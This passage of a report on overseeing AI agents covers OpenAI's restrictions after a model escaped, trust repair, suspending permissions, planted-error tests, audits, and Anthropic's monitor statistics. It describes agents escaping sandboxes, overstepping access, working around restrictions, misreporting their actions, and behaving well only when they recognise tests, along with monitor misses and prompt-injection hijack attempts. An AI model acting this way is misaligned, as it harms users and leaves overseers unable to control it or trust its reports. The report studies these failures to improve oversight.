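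After the September escape, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on October 1 without internet access. The company also resumed using the models internally, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

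The second restoration had a better basis than the first. A model without internet access has far fewer ways to reach another company's systems, whatever its tendencies. The search for flaws is harder to interpret, because finding and fixing ten flaws doesn't show how many are left.

An organization can estimate how many flaws are left by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 10 flaws, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of the flaws the first team missed, its 8 flaws are 40% of the total, which is therefore about 20. The teams found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain. Two teams of similar AI agents would probably miss many of the same flaws, which would make this estimate too low.

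Outside checks were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

### What customers, courts and governments changed

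The closest evidence on how businesses responded comes from two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August results for only those organizations that deploy autonomous agents.

| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or are building toward it | 75% | 56% |
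| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The first row combines firms that already allow unreviewed changes with firms that plan to. In August, 32% already allowed them and 24% were building toward it. The whole drop from 75% to 56% could therefore come from canceled plans, without any firm revoking an agent's permission.

The two surveys also had different respondents, all of whom chose to take part. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), but this doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, which would be unusually fast growth for one month, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

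If firms did become more cautious, it isn't clear why. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents over the next few weeks involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Also, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment said an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. But that question covered a whole year, so those failures can't easily explain a change in one month.

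A firm may also expect to keep human approval without spending more on it. In July, 31% of respondents named human review as their fastest-growing investment in reliability, and in August 30% did. Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, so a firm that keeps the approval step without giving reviewers more time may get little protection from it.

Governments have so far mostly announced intentions. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", though its direct effects were minor, and that the government was planning tighter controls on AI. US lawmakers have called for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the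 Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit won't restrict anything until a court issues an order, and if it takes as long as the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, developers will have replaced their models several times by then. In the meantime, OpenAI will probably set most of the restrictions on its own models.

### What repairs trust

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, propose four stages for regaining trust. The organization first acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation, and stops anything it already knows to be dangerous. It then diagnoses the causes, makes reforms based on the diagnosis, and finally evaluates whether the reforms worked. They expect a diagnosis to damage trust if it comes too late, or so early that it is wrong.

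OpenAI's response fits these stages only loosely. It announced its new safeguards on August 18 and published its diagnosis eight days later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which links to a technical report and METR's investigation. Acting early on known causes is consistent with the theory, and OpenAI may well have known more than it had published. But it took 84 days to notify Australia, which is harder to defend because the people who ran the portal couldn't look for damage they hadn't heard about.

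Gillespie and Dietz based their four-stage theory of employees' trust in their employer on earlier research and case studies, and did not test it. One finding they draw on is that rules an organization adopts voluntarily repair trust better than rules imposed on it, because people see a voluntary rule as a sign of good intentions. This could mislead an AI company's customers. A legal requirement may protect them better, because the company can't drop it when it becomes expensive, as it can with a voluntary rule.

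How an organization should respond also depends on whether people see the failure as one of competence or integrity. Gillespie and Dietz cite an experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in which apologies worked better after failures of competence and denials worked better after failures of integrity. The suggested explanation is that people treat good performance as strong evidence of ability because it is hard to fake, but give honest behavior less weight because dishonest people can act honestly when it suits them. An apology for dishonesty therefore mostly confirms the dishonesty. Gillespie and Dietz still advise organizations against denial, because insiders often know the truth. After a failure of integrity, they expect controls to work better than displays of good character.

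The distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity is useful for AI agents, even if it is unclear whether an agent can have integrity in the human sense. Deleting the wrong database because an instruction was ambiguous is an error of competence. It is a different problem if an agent works around a restriction it has recognized or gives a false account of what it did, because that agent may also behave well in the tests meant to show it has improved.

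Suppose a vendor releases a fix, and engineers think there is a 50% chance that it failed. If it failed, the agent still misbehaves in 1 in 100 relevant situations. The engineers run 300 tests and see no misbehavior. If the original problem was an ordinary error of competence, this result lowers the chance that the fix failed from 50% to about 5%. But if the agent recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. After a failure by an agent that can recognize tests, an organization learns far more from testing whether its controls would stop the agent than from watching how the agent behaves.

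Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested trust repair with AI directly. They had 300 people classify images with help from a simulated AI. Half saw shapes and half saw animals, some familiar and some they could not have identified themselves. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it apologized, denied responsibility, promised to improve, announced that its model had been updated, or made no attempt at repair.

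The AI was equally accurate in all five conditions, so the differences in people's trust came from what they had read, and at most one of the resulting levels of trust could have been exactly right. Trust recovered most after the announcement of a model update, ending up higher than before the errors. An apology was the next most effective, followed by a promise, no repair attempt, and finally denial.

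The participants had some reason to believe the announcement, because the AI did improve. In practice, an update can fix one problem and introduce another, and the old model's record is weaker evidence about the new one. A vendor that announces a new model after an incident may therefore gain trust when its customers know least about how the system behaves.

Participants also used the AI's accuracy on familiar images to decide whether to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Firms are likely to judge a restored agent the same way. They can see that it writes good code again and may conclude that it is safe with customer data, although good code is poor evidence of that.

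The poor result for denial should also be read with care, because the AI in the experiment had made the errors. Organizations do sometimes deny real failures. Johnson and colleagues describe how a vice president of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying when she reported harmful advice from the association's chatbot, and later retracted the accusation. But a denial can also be true. If Amazon is right that a misconfigured role caused its December outage, saying so may not win much trust, but it would point engineers to the correct repair.

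All of this research measures whether people trust a system again, without measuring whether that trust is justified. An apology can restore trust in a system that is as dangerous as before, and a careful engineer may remain suspicious of one that is now safe. An organization needs evidence about the system and its controls to decide which permissions to restrict or restore.

### Which permissions to suspend and when to restore them

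An organization should restrict an agent's permissions when it suspects a problem, but it can wait for a diagnosis before restoring them. An unnecessary pause usually loses hours of work, while an agent that keeps running can add to the damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

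When an organization suspends a permission, it helps to write down the conditions for restoring it that same day. Caution after a serious error tends to fade, and a team that sets the conditions months later will be tempted to choose ones the agent already meets. Someone outside the team that wants the permission restored should check whether the conditions have been met.

The table is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and no study has tested it as a whole. If a failure fits more than one row, the organization should meet the conditions in each of those rows.

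| Kind of failure | What to suspend | Evidence to require before restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake in work that is easy to undo | Automatic approval for that type of task | A sample of similar tasks with no more errors than people make |
| Serious mistake from a misunderstood or incomplete instruction | Permission to delete, overwrite, send or pay; the agent can still read and draft | A known cause, clean reruns of the incident and variations on it, and a tested way to undo the action |
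| Access that the agent should never have had | The credentials or connection, for every agent with the same setup | A test in which the new limit blocks the access, and a search of old logs for earlier use |
| Working around a known restriction, or hiding an action | All unsupervised action, by every agent built on the same model | Controls that hold when outside testers make the agent try to defeat them; good behavior alone is not enough |
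| A harmful action that a reviewer or monitor missed | Permissions that the organization granted because of that check | A measured detection rate for this kind of action |
| Harm with no known cause | Every permission that could repeat it | A diagnosis, or a limit that prevents the harm whatever the cause |

Suppose a firm's coding agent deletes a table of live customer data while cleaning up after a test. The firm suspends the agent's permission to change live systems but lets it keep reading code and working on disposable copies. The firm also saves the logs, restores the data, and suspends the same permission for its customer service agent, which runs on the same model.

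The engineers find two causes. The instruction did not specify which environment to clean, and the agent's credentials covered live systems as well as test ones, so the failure belongs in both the second and third rows. Narrower credentials are enough for most test cleanup, and the engineers can restore the agent's permission to do it once they have confirmed that the new credentials can't reach live data.

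Some jobs still require the agent to delete live data, about 1,000 times a year. The engineers test the agent on 300 variations of the incident in a copy of the system, and it makes no wrong deletions. By the rule of three, it could still be wrong up to 1% of the time, or about 10 times a year. If each wrong deletion costs $50,000, the firm could lose up to $500,000 a year.

The alternative is to have an engineer approve each deletion. At five minutes per approval and $100 an hour, this costs about $8,300 a year, which is clearly worth paying if the engineer catches even a tenth of the wrong deletions. But the firm would still be exposed to the ones she misses.

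The firm can do better by making deletions reversible. If the system keeps deleted data for 30 days and each restoration costs $500, ten wrong deletions would cost about $5,000, less than the approvals. The firm could then reasonably let the agent delete data by itself, provided that somebody would notice a wrong deletion within 30 days and that the agent can't empty the backup. The 300 tests were the same in both cases, so the permission was restored mainly because failures became cheaper. When the vendor replaces the model, the engineers will have to run the tests again, but the backup will work as it did before.

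## Testing oversight with planted errors and random audits

When reviewers report no severe failures, either the agent is safe or the reviewers are missing its failures. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an agent's last 100,000 tasks included 10 severe failures or none, and the reviewers found nothing. Reviewers who catch 5% of severe failures would miss all ten about 60% of the time, so their report lowers the probability of the ten failures only from 50% to about 37%. Reviewers who catch 80% would miss all ten about one time in ten million, so the same report from them would almost rule out the ten failures. To interpret the report, the manager needs to know the detection rate, which ordinary work doesn't reveal.

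An organization can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting a known number of harmless ones in real work and counting how many go unnoticed. The agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, but that matters less here because planted errors test the reviewer. They don't show how often the agent fails, so the organization also has to audit a sample of the agent's finished tasks.

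### How to plant an error

For AI agents, planted errors are still mostly a proposal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest putting known errors, which they call canaries, into an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one would take a break, rotate to other work or retrain. They didn't test the idea. A firm whose engineers approve an agent's changes to live systems could do it as follows:

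1. Choose the failures. The firm starts from its list of things the agent must never do, and adds past incidents and near misses. It might choose deleting live data, sending a password outside the company, and switching off a log, each in obvious and subtle versions.
2. Make them harmless. For permission prompts, the firm can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. If reviewers read whole code changes, the firm can use a fake password and a dummy database, and block the planted change from going live even if everyone approves it.
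3. Insert them without warning. Reviewers should know that the program exists, but not when a planted error will come or what it will be. The timing should be random, because errors planted only on Monday mornings measure how alert people are on Monday mornings.
4. Record the catches and misses, along with false alarms on genuine work. The firm should also record the reviewer's reason, since someone who rejects a change for its formatting hasn't noticed the password in it.
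5. Tell the reviewer the result immediately, then have her review the genuine work without the planted error. Otherwise a real failure in the same change could go unread.
6. Repeat with new errors, and retire the ones that everybody catches.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in this way. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The machines were set to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise,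 staff inspect the bag further. If she doesn't respond to a projected threat in time, she gets a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect real skill by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores help distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well screeners would do against a smuggler. Even the 79% depends on which items the airport chose and how well the testers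 hid them.

Buser and colleagues also think airports should keep running covert tests. A screener who has only ever seen projected threats may relax when the machine shows that no projection is present, even though that is when the threat could be real. An engineer who flags a suspicious command and learns that it isn't a test could make the same mistake.

It is less certain that projection improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin, Scientific American) describes an experiment in which screeners found more threats while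 viewing a set of images with many threats, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that the benefit of such a burst wears off over a few dozen images, so a firm should spread out its planted errors instead of holding an annual test week.

### What planted errors do to reviewers

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments on whether planted targets help people find rare real ones. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts into 250 ordinary displays and gave feedback after each planted one, students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

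The second experiment had two possible targets, T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often. They didn't look at more items before giving up. Reviewers at a firm that mostly plants deletion commands could therefore get good at spotting deletions but still miss data leaks. Reviewing code is very different from finding letters, though, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of one category, such as weapons, would help people find the whole category.

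The last experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Without feedback, students improved only on the letter that the researchers planted often. With feedback, they also improved somewhat on the letter planted less often. The researchers concluded that planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets, and that this doesn't require feedback, but they still recommend giving feedback.

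Expecting more targets can also make people see ones that aren't there. Chen and Howe had people search simulated breast scans, 4% of which contained a tumor, and planted enough extra tumors to raise this to 44%. They compared this with having two people read each image, which takes about as much work. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people who searched the sets with planted tumors probably found more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People had become more willing to say "tumor" without getting better at telling tumors from harmless spots. The experiment was small, with 14 first readers, and no firm would plant errors in 40% of its work.

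Chen and Howe point out that this many false alarms would be too costly in cancer screening, but severe misbehavior may justify more of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions, reviewers raised 100 false alarms. Tripling that adds 200, which would cost about $1,700 if each takes five minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If a severe failure costs $1 million, the extra suspicion breaks even if it stops one more failure in every 600 such batches. This calculation leaves out engineers' irritation, which could matter more than the expense if they start bypassing review.

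### Meeting failures in training

An organization can also let reviewers experience failures before they start work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students in the Berlin life-support simulation. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

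Experiencing missed alarms in training helped students catch faults that the aid missed later. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. By the next missed alarm, the rates were nearly equal (22% and 18%), presumably because the students who had only heard the warning had learned from the first one.

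At the end of the session, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, and the training made no difference. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more than the others did.

Bahner and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by the same Berlin group that had the opposite pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they showed no sign of watching the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. Checking didn't always prevent mistakes, either. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that between 20% and 75% of participants in the group's 2008 experiments followed a wrong diagnosis, some of them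 after a complete check.

This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. Exposure to failures can make the bias less common, as the later Berlin experiment with an early failure suggests, but the benefit can be very narrow. In a University of Illinois experiment described by the Illinois News Bureau, 16 volunteers learned to spot knives in X-ray images more efficiently, but their improvement didn't carry over to knives of other sizes. An organization that trains its reviewers on failures should cover each way the agent can fail, including those that trigger no alarm.

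### How precise a detection rate is

Suppose the firm plants 50 errors in a quarter and its reviewers catch 40, a detection rate of 80%. Reviewers who were somewhat better or worse than this could also have caught 40 by luck. If the true rate is d, the share they catch out of 50 varies around d with a standard deviation of √(d(1 − d)/50). A 95% interval includes every value of d that is within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed rate:

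|0.80 − d| ≤ 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/50)

Solving this gives a range from about 67% to 89%. With 8 catches out of 10, the range would be 49% to 94%, and with 400 out of 500 it would be 76% to 83%. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a good team from one that catches 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, but not enough to track small changes. If the team catches 34 out of 50 next quarter, its score falls from 80% to 68%, but the drop could easily be chance.

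The interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of planted errors. Suppose reviewers caught all 30 obvious errors but only 10 of the 20 subtle ones. The overall catch rate is 80%, but if real failures are mostly subtle, reviewers would catch closer to 50% of them. The firm should report the two rates separately, even though the interval for subtle errors is very wide (30% to 70%).

Scores for individual reviewers need far more data. If every reviewer on a team of 20 has a true detection rate of 80% and meets 10 planted errors, two or three of them will probably score 60% or lower by bad luck. Buser and colleagues measured this problem as reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. They found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or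 for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long raises this to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so doubling 100 threats to 200 would raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82.

If 3% of changes contain planted errors, an engineer who reviews 20 changes a day would take about eight months to encounter 100 planted errors. Most software firms should therefore use planted errors to judge the team and the review process rather than individual engineers. They could still tell each engineer privately which errors she missed.

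### Choosing which tasks to audit

In an audit, someone examines finished tasks carefully, whether or not anybody suspected a problem. Take the 100,000 tasks with 10 severe failures again. The firm audits 2% of them at random, and its auditors recognize half of the failures they examine. Each failure then has a 2% × 50% = 1% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten is

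1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

So the audit finds no failures nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of finding one to 95% would be expensive, because the firm would have to audit about 52% of tasks at random.

The firm can do much better if it knows where severe failures are likely. Suppose it audits 20% of the 5,000 riskiest tasks, ten times the original rate. These might include tasks in which the agent could delete live data or send something outside the company. To keep the total at 2,000 audits, the firm audits just over 1% of the rest. The table compares this with a reviewer who looks at every task and catches 5% of the severe failures, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session.

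| Method | Tasks examined | Chance of finding each failure | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Risk-based audit, if all ten are among the riskiest tasks | 2,000 | 10% | 65% |
| Risk-based audit, if none of them are | 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Quick review of every task | 100,000 | 5% | 40% |

The risk-based audit may also take less time than the quick review. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 audits take about 670 hours, while 100,000 reviews take about 830 hours even at 30 seconds each. However, unlike review, an audit finds a dangerous action too late to stop it, so audits can replace review only for actions that the firm can undo. For other actions, audits mainly help the firm discover that reviewers are missing dangerous ones.

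The third row of the table shows why it is useful to keep auditing some low-risk tasks. If the firm is wrong about where failures occur, concentrating on the riskiest tasks halves its chance of finding one, but auditing only those tasks would cut that chance to zero. Auditing some tasks of every kind also lets the firm estimate the total number of failures, if it weights each one correctly. A failure found among the riskiest tasks counts as about 10, because the audit had a 10% chance of finding it. One found among the other tasks counts as about 190. An estimate based on a single failure is extremely rough, but an unweighted count of the failures found would be far too low.

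An audit that finds no severe failures is weak evidence of safety. If 2,000 random audits find none and auditors detect 50% of severe failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/(0.5 × 2,000), or 0.3%. That would allow 300 severe failures in 100,000 tasks, so the audits can't rule out ten. The 50% detection rate is also an assumption until the firm tests its auditors by planting errors in the tasks they review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions. An auditor who reads only the summary could miss anything the agent left out.

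### How these tests can mislead

Reviewers may recognize a planted error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images that other screeners had rated for realism. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made screeners roughly 6.5 percentage points more likely to find it. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

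They also found that projecting threats onto moderately complex bags made the images more realistic. For an agent, the equivalent is to hide the planted error in a change of ordinary length and style, instead of sending a reviewer three suspicious lines on their own. The firm can check whether planted errors are recognizable by asking a few engineers who don't review the agent to sort them from genuine incidents. If these engineers can reliably tell them apart, the reviewers probably can too.

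Reviewers can also learn to recognize the particular errors being planted. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years to more than 90%. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Screeners also became harder to compare because so many scored near the top. In the last half-year, it took 189 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 in the first half-year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. In a software team, one engineer can also warn the others about a planted error in a chat message, so a firm should vary the errors between people.

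Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. A reviewer who fears for her job has a reason to flag anything that resembles a planted error, because this improves her score, but the extra flags slow everybody down. The firm can discourage this by counting false alarms as well as catches and deciding in advance who may see individual results. If most of the team misses the same error, the problem is probably the tool or the workload.

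A firm can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of. The experiments with letters, alarms and knives all suggest that practice on one kind of failure may do little to help people catch another, so an 80% detection rate applies only to the kinds the firm planted. To measure how well its reviewers' skill transfers, a firm that has thought of 13 kinds of failure could use ten in its regular program and save the other three for a yearly test. A team that catches 80% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the reserved ones would probably do badly against a new kind. Random audits also help, because an auditor who goes through everything the agent did on a task may notice a failure the firm hadn't thought of.

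Audits lose this advantage if they cover only cases that have already been flagged. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its automated monitor in real use has this limitation, because the company examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Anthropic found harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor.

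The monitor may well be safer, but these percentages also depend on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, which Anthropic's post doesn't report. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 2,600 of the monitored ones. Each group would then contain about 60 flagged sessions with serious harm, so the monitor would have made no difference to that number. The comparison also leaves out any harm the pipeline failed to flag. Anthropic could address both problems by auditing a random sample of the unflagged sessions and publishing how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged.

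## Dividing the watching between people and automated monitors

A firm that plants errors in its agent's work may find that its reviewers miss most of them. It can try to improve the reviewers or hand much of the checking to an automated monitor. The best current monitors do much better than hurried people at routine checking. But they also miss errors, and people who rely on a monitor will have trouble noticing the ones it misses.

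### What Anthropic's monitor caught

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. The monitor's rate stayed flat as sessions went on, unlike the testers' rate. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

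| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only 5% of the ones it allowed, so the commands that got past the monitor were also harder for people to recognize. Requiring approval from both a person and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. If a firm adds a monitor and still asks hurried people to approve every command, their reviews will add almost no protection.

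Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions is weaker evidence. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those under the monitor and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on where Anthropic set the threshold for serious harm. But the flagging rates are unknown, and an AI model did the grading. The sessions also date from May and June, before the monitor became the default, so people who had chosen to switch it on may have been doing different work.

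Some actions the monitor stopped inside Anthropic would have been easy for a busy person to approve. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Both look like reasonable next steps unless the reviewer considers where the report is going or what else the role allows.

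Two outside companies also tested the monitor. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in content it read, and none succeeded with the monitor on. This second test gives little evidence of how much the monitor added, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without the monitor. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

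### What monitors miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same monitor, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what an employee authorized. That is higher than the 11% it missed in the later experiment, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the two results don't conflict.

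In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request may not expect it to overwrite the code's shared history. Software has trouble judging what the user meant, but the user knows and could settle the question in a few seconds.

Anthropic could have reduced misses by accepting more false alarms. The monitor starts with a fast filter, which missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Over 200 harmless actions, the second stage reduces interruptions from about 17 to about one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) also found that, across many AI monitors, those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of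 −0.54).

When dangerous actions are rare, even a monitor with a 0.4% false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) discusses this problem as the base-rate fallacy. If 10 actions in a million are dangerous, the monitor will block about 8 of them along with 4,000 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed all the blocked actions would find one real danger in about 480. This is far better than the one in 100,000 they would find by reviewing every action, but people still get bored doing this work.

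A monitor's miss rate also depends heavily on the work it monitors. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's monitor on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent could go, and measured a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). They point out that this was a stress test on a different workload and doesn't contradict the 17%. But a firm whose engineers give their agents vague instructions can't assume the 17% applies to it.

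A firm also can't assume that its monitor will perform as steadily in long sessions as Anthropic's did. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. Developers' own monitoring has had gaps too. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported some at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, and METR (2026) found others at Anthropic, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

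### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent erodes the abilities needed to supervise it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work all day does less of that work herself, loses track of what is going on, and gets worse at judging it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over as their systems become more capable.

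The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, which it predicts but doesn't measure. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users may then approve work even less carefully. This could happen without any developer intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose designing the work around the reviewer. A tool might have reviewers write down their own decision before it shows them the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so reviewers can judge them together. A firm should keep the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people seldom read them closely and the explanations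 can be wrong. They acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that constant approval prompts exhaust people, and they want automated checks to handle whatever doesn't need human judgment. The main difficulty is that an engineer with a good monitor might go weeks without judging a single command, which saves her attention but gives her less practice. How much this matters depends on how quickly skills fade.

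### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to spot growths in the bowel. The centers then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it, 795 in the three months before the AI arrived and 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced.

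Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of these colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On days with the AI, they found at least one in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than before they had any AI.

Something other than lost skill could explain this. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to settle this. Zhou also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

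*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in this one study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for the effect and not found it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before the period with AI to 27.2% after it among experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with the 31% fall that the Polish study estimated for adenomas.

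Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. This is only mildly reassuring for software firms, whose engineers are more like the Polish doctors because they work with an agent every day. If a monitor fails, they will have to cope without first having time away from AI to recover any lost skill.

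Colonoscopy is an imperfect comparison for supervising agents. Doctors find something in about a quarter of patients, so they get regular practice, and they still do the whole examination by hand. An engineer may stop writing code and never encounter a severe failure, so the effect on her could well be larger. The Polish result makes Mitchell and colleagues' concern more plausible, but nobody has yet shown that supervising agents causes a similar loss.

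### Whether AI monitors become complacent

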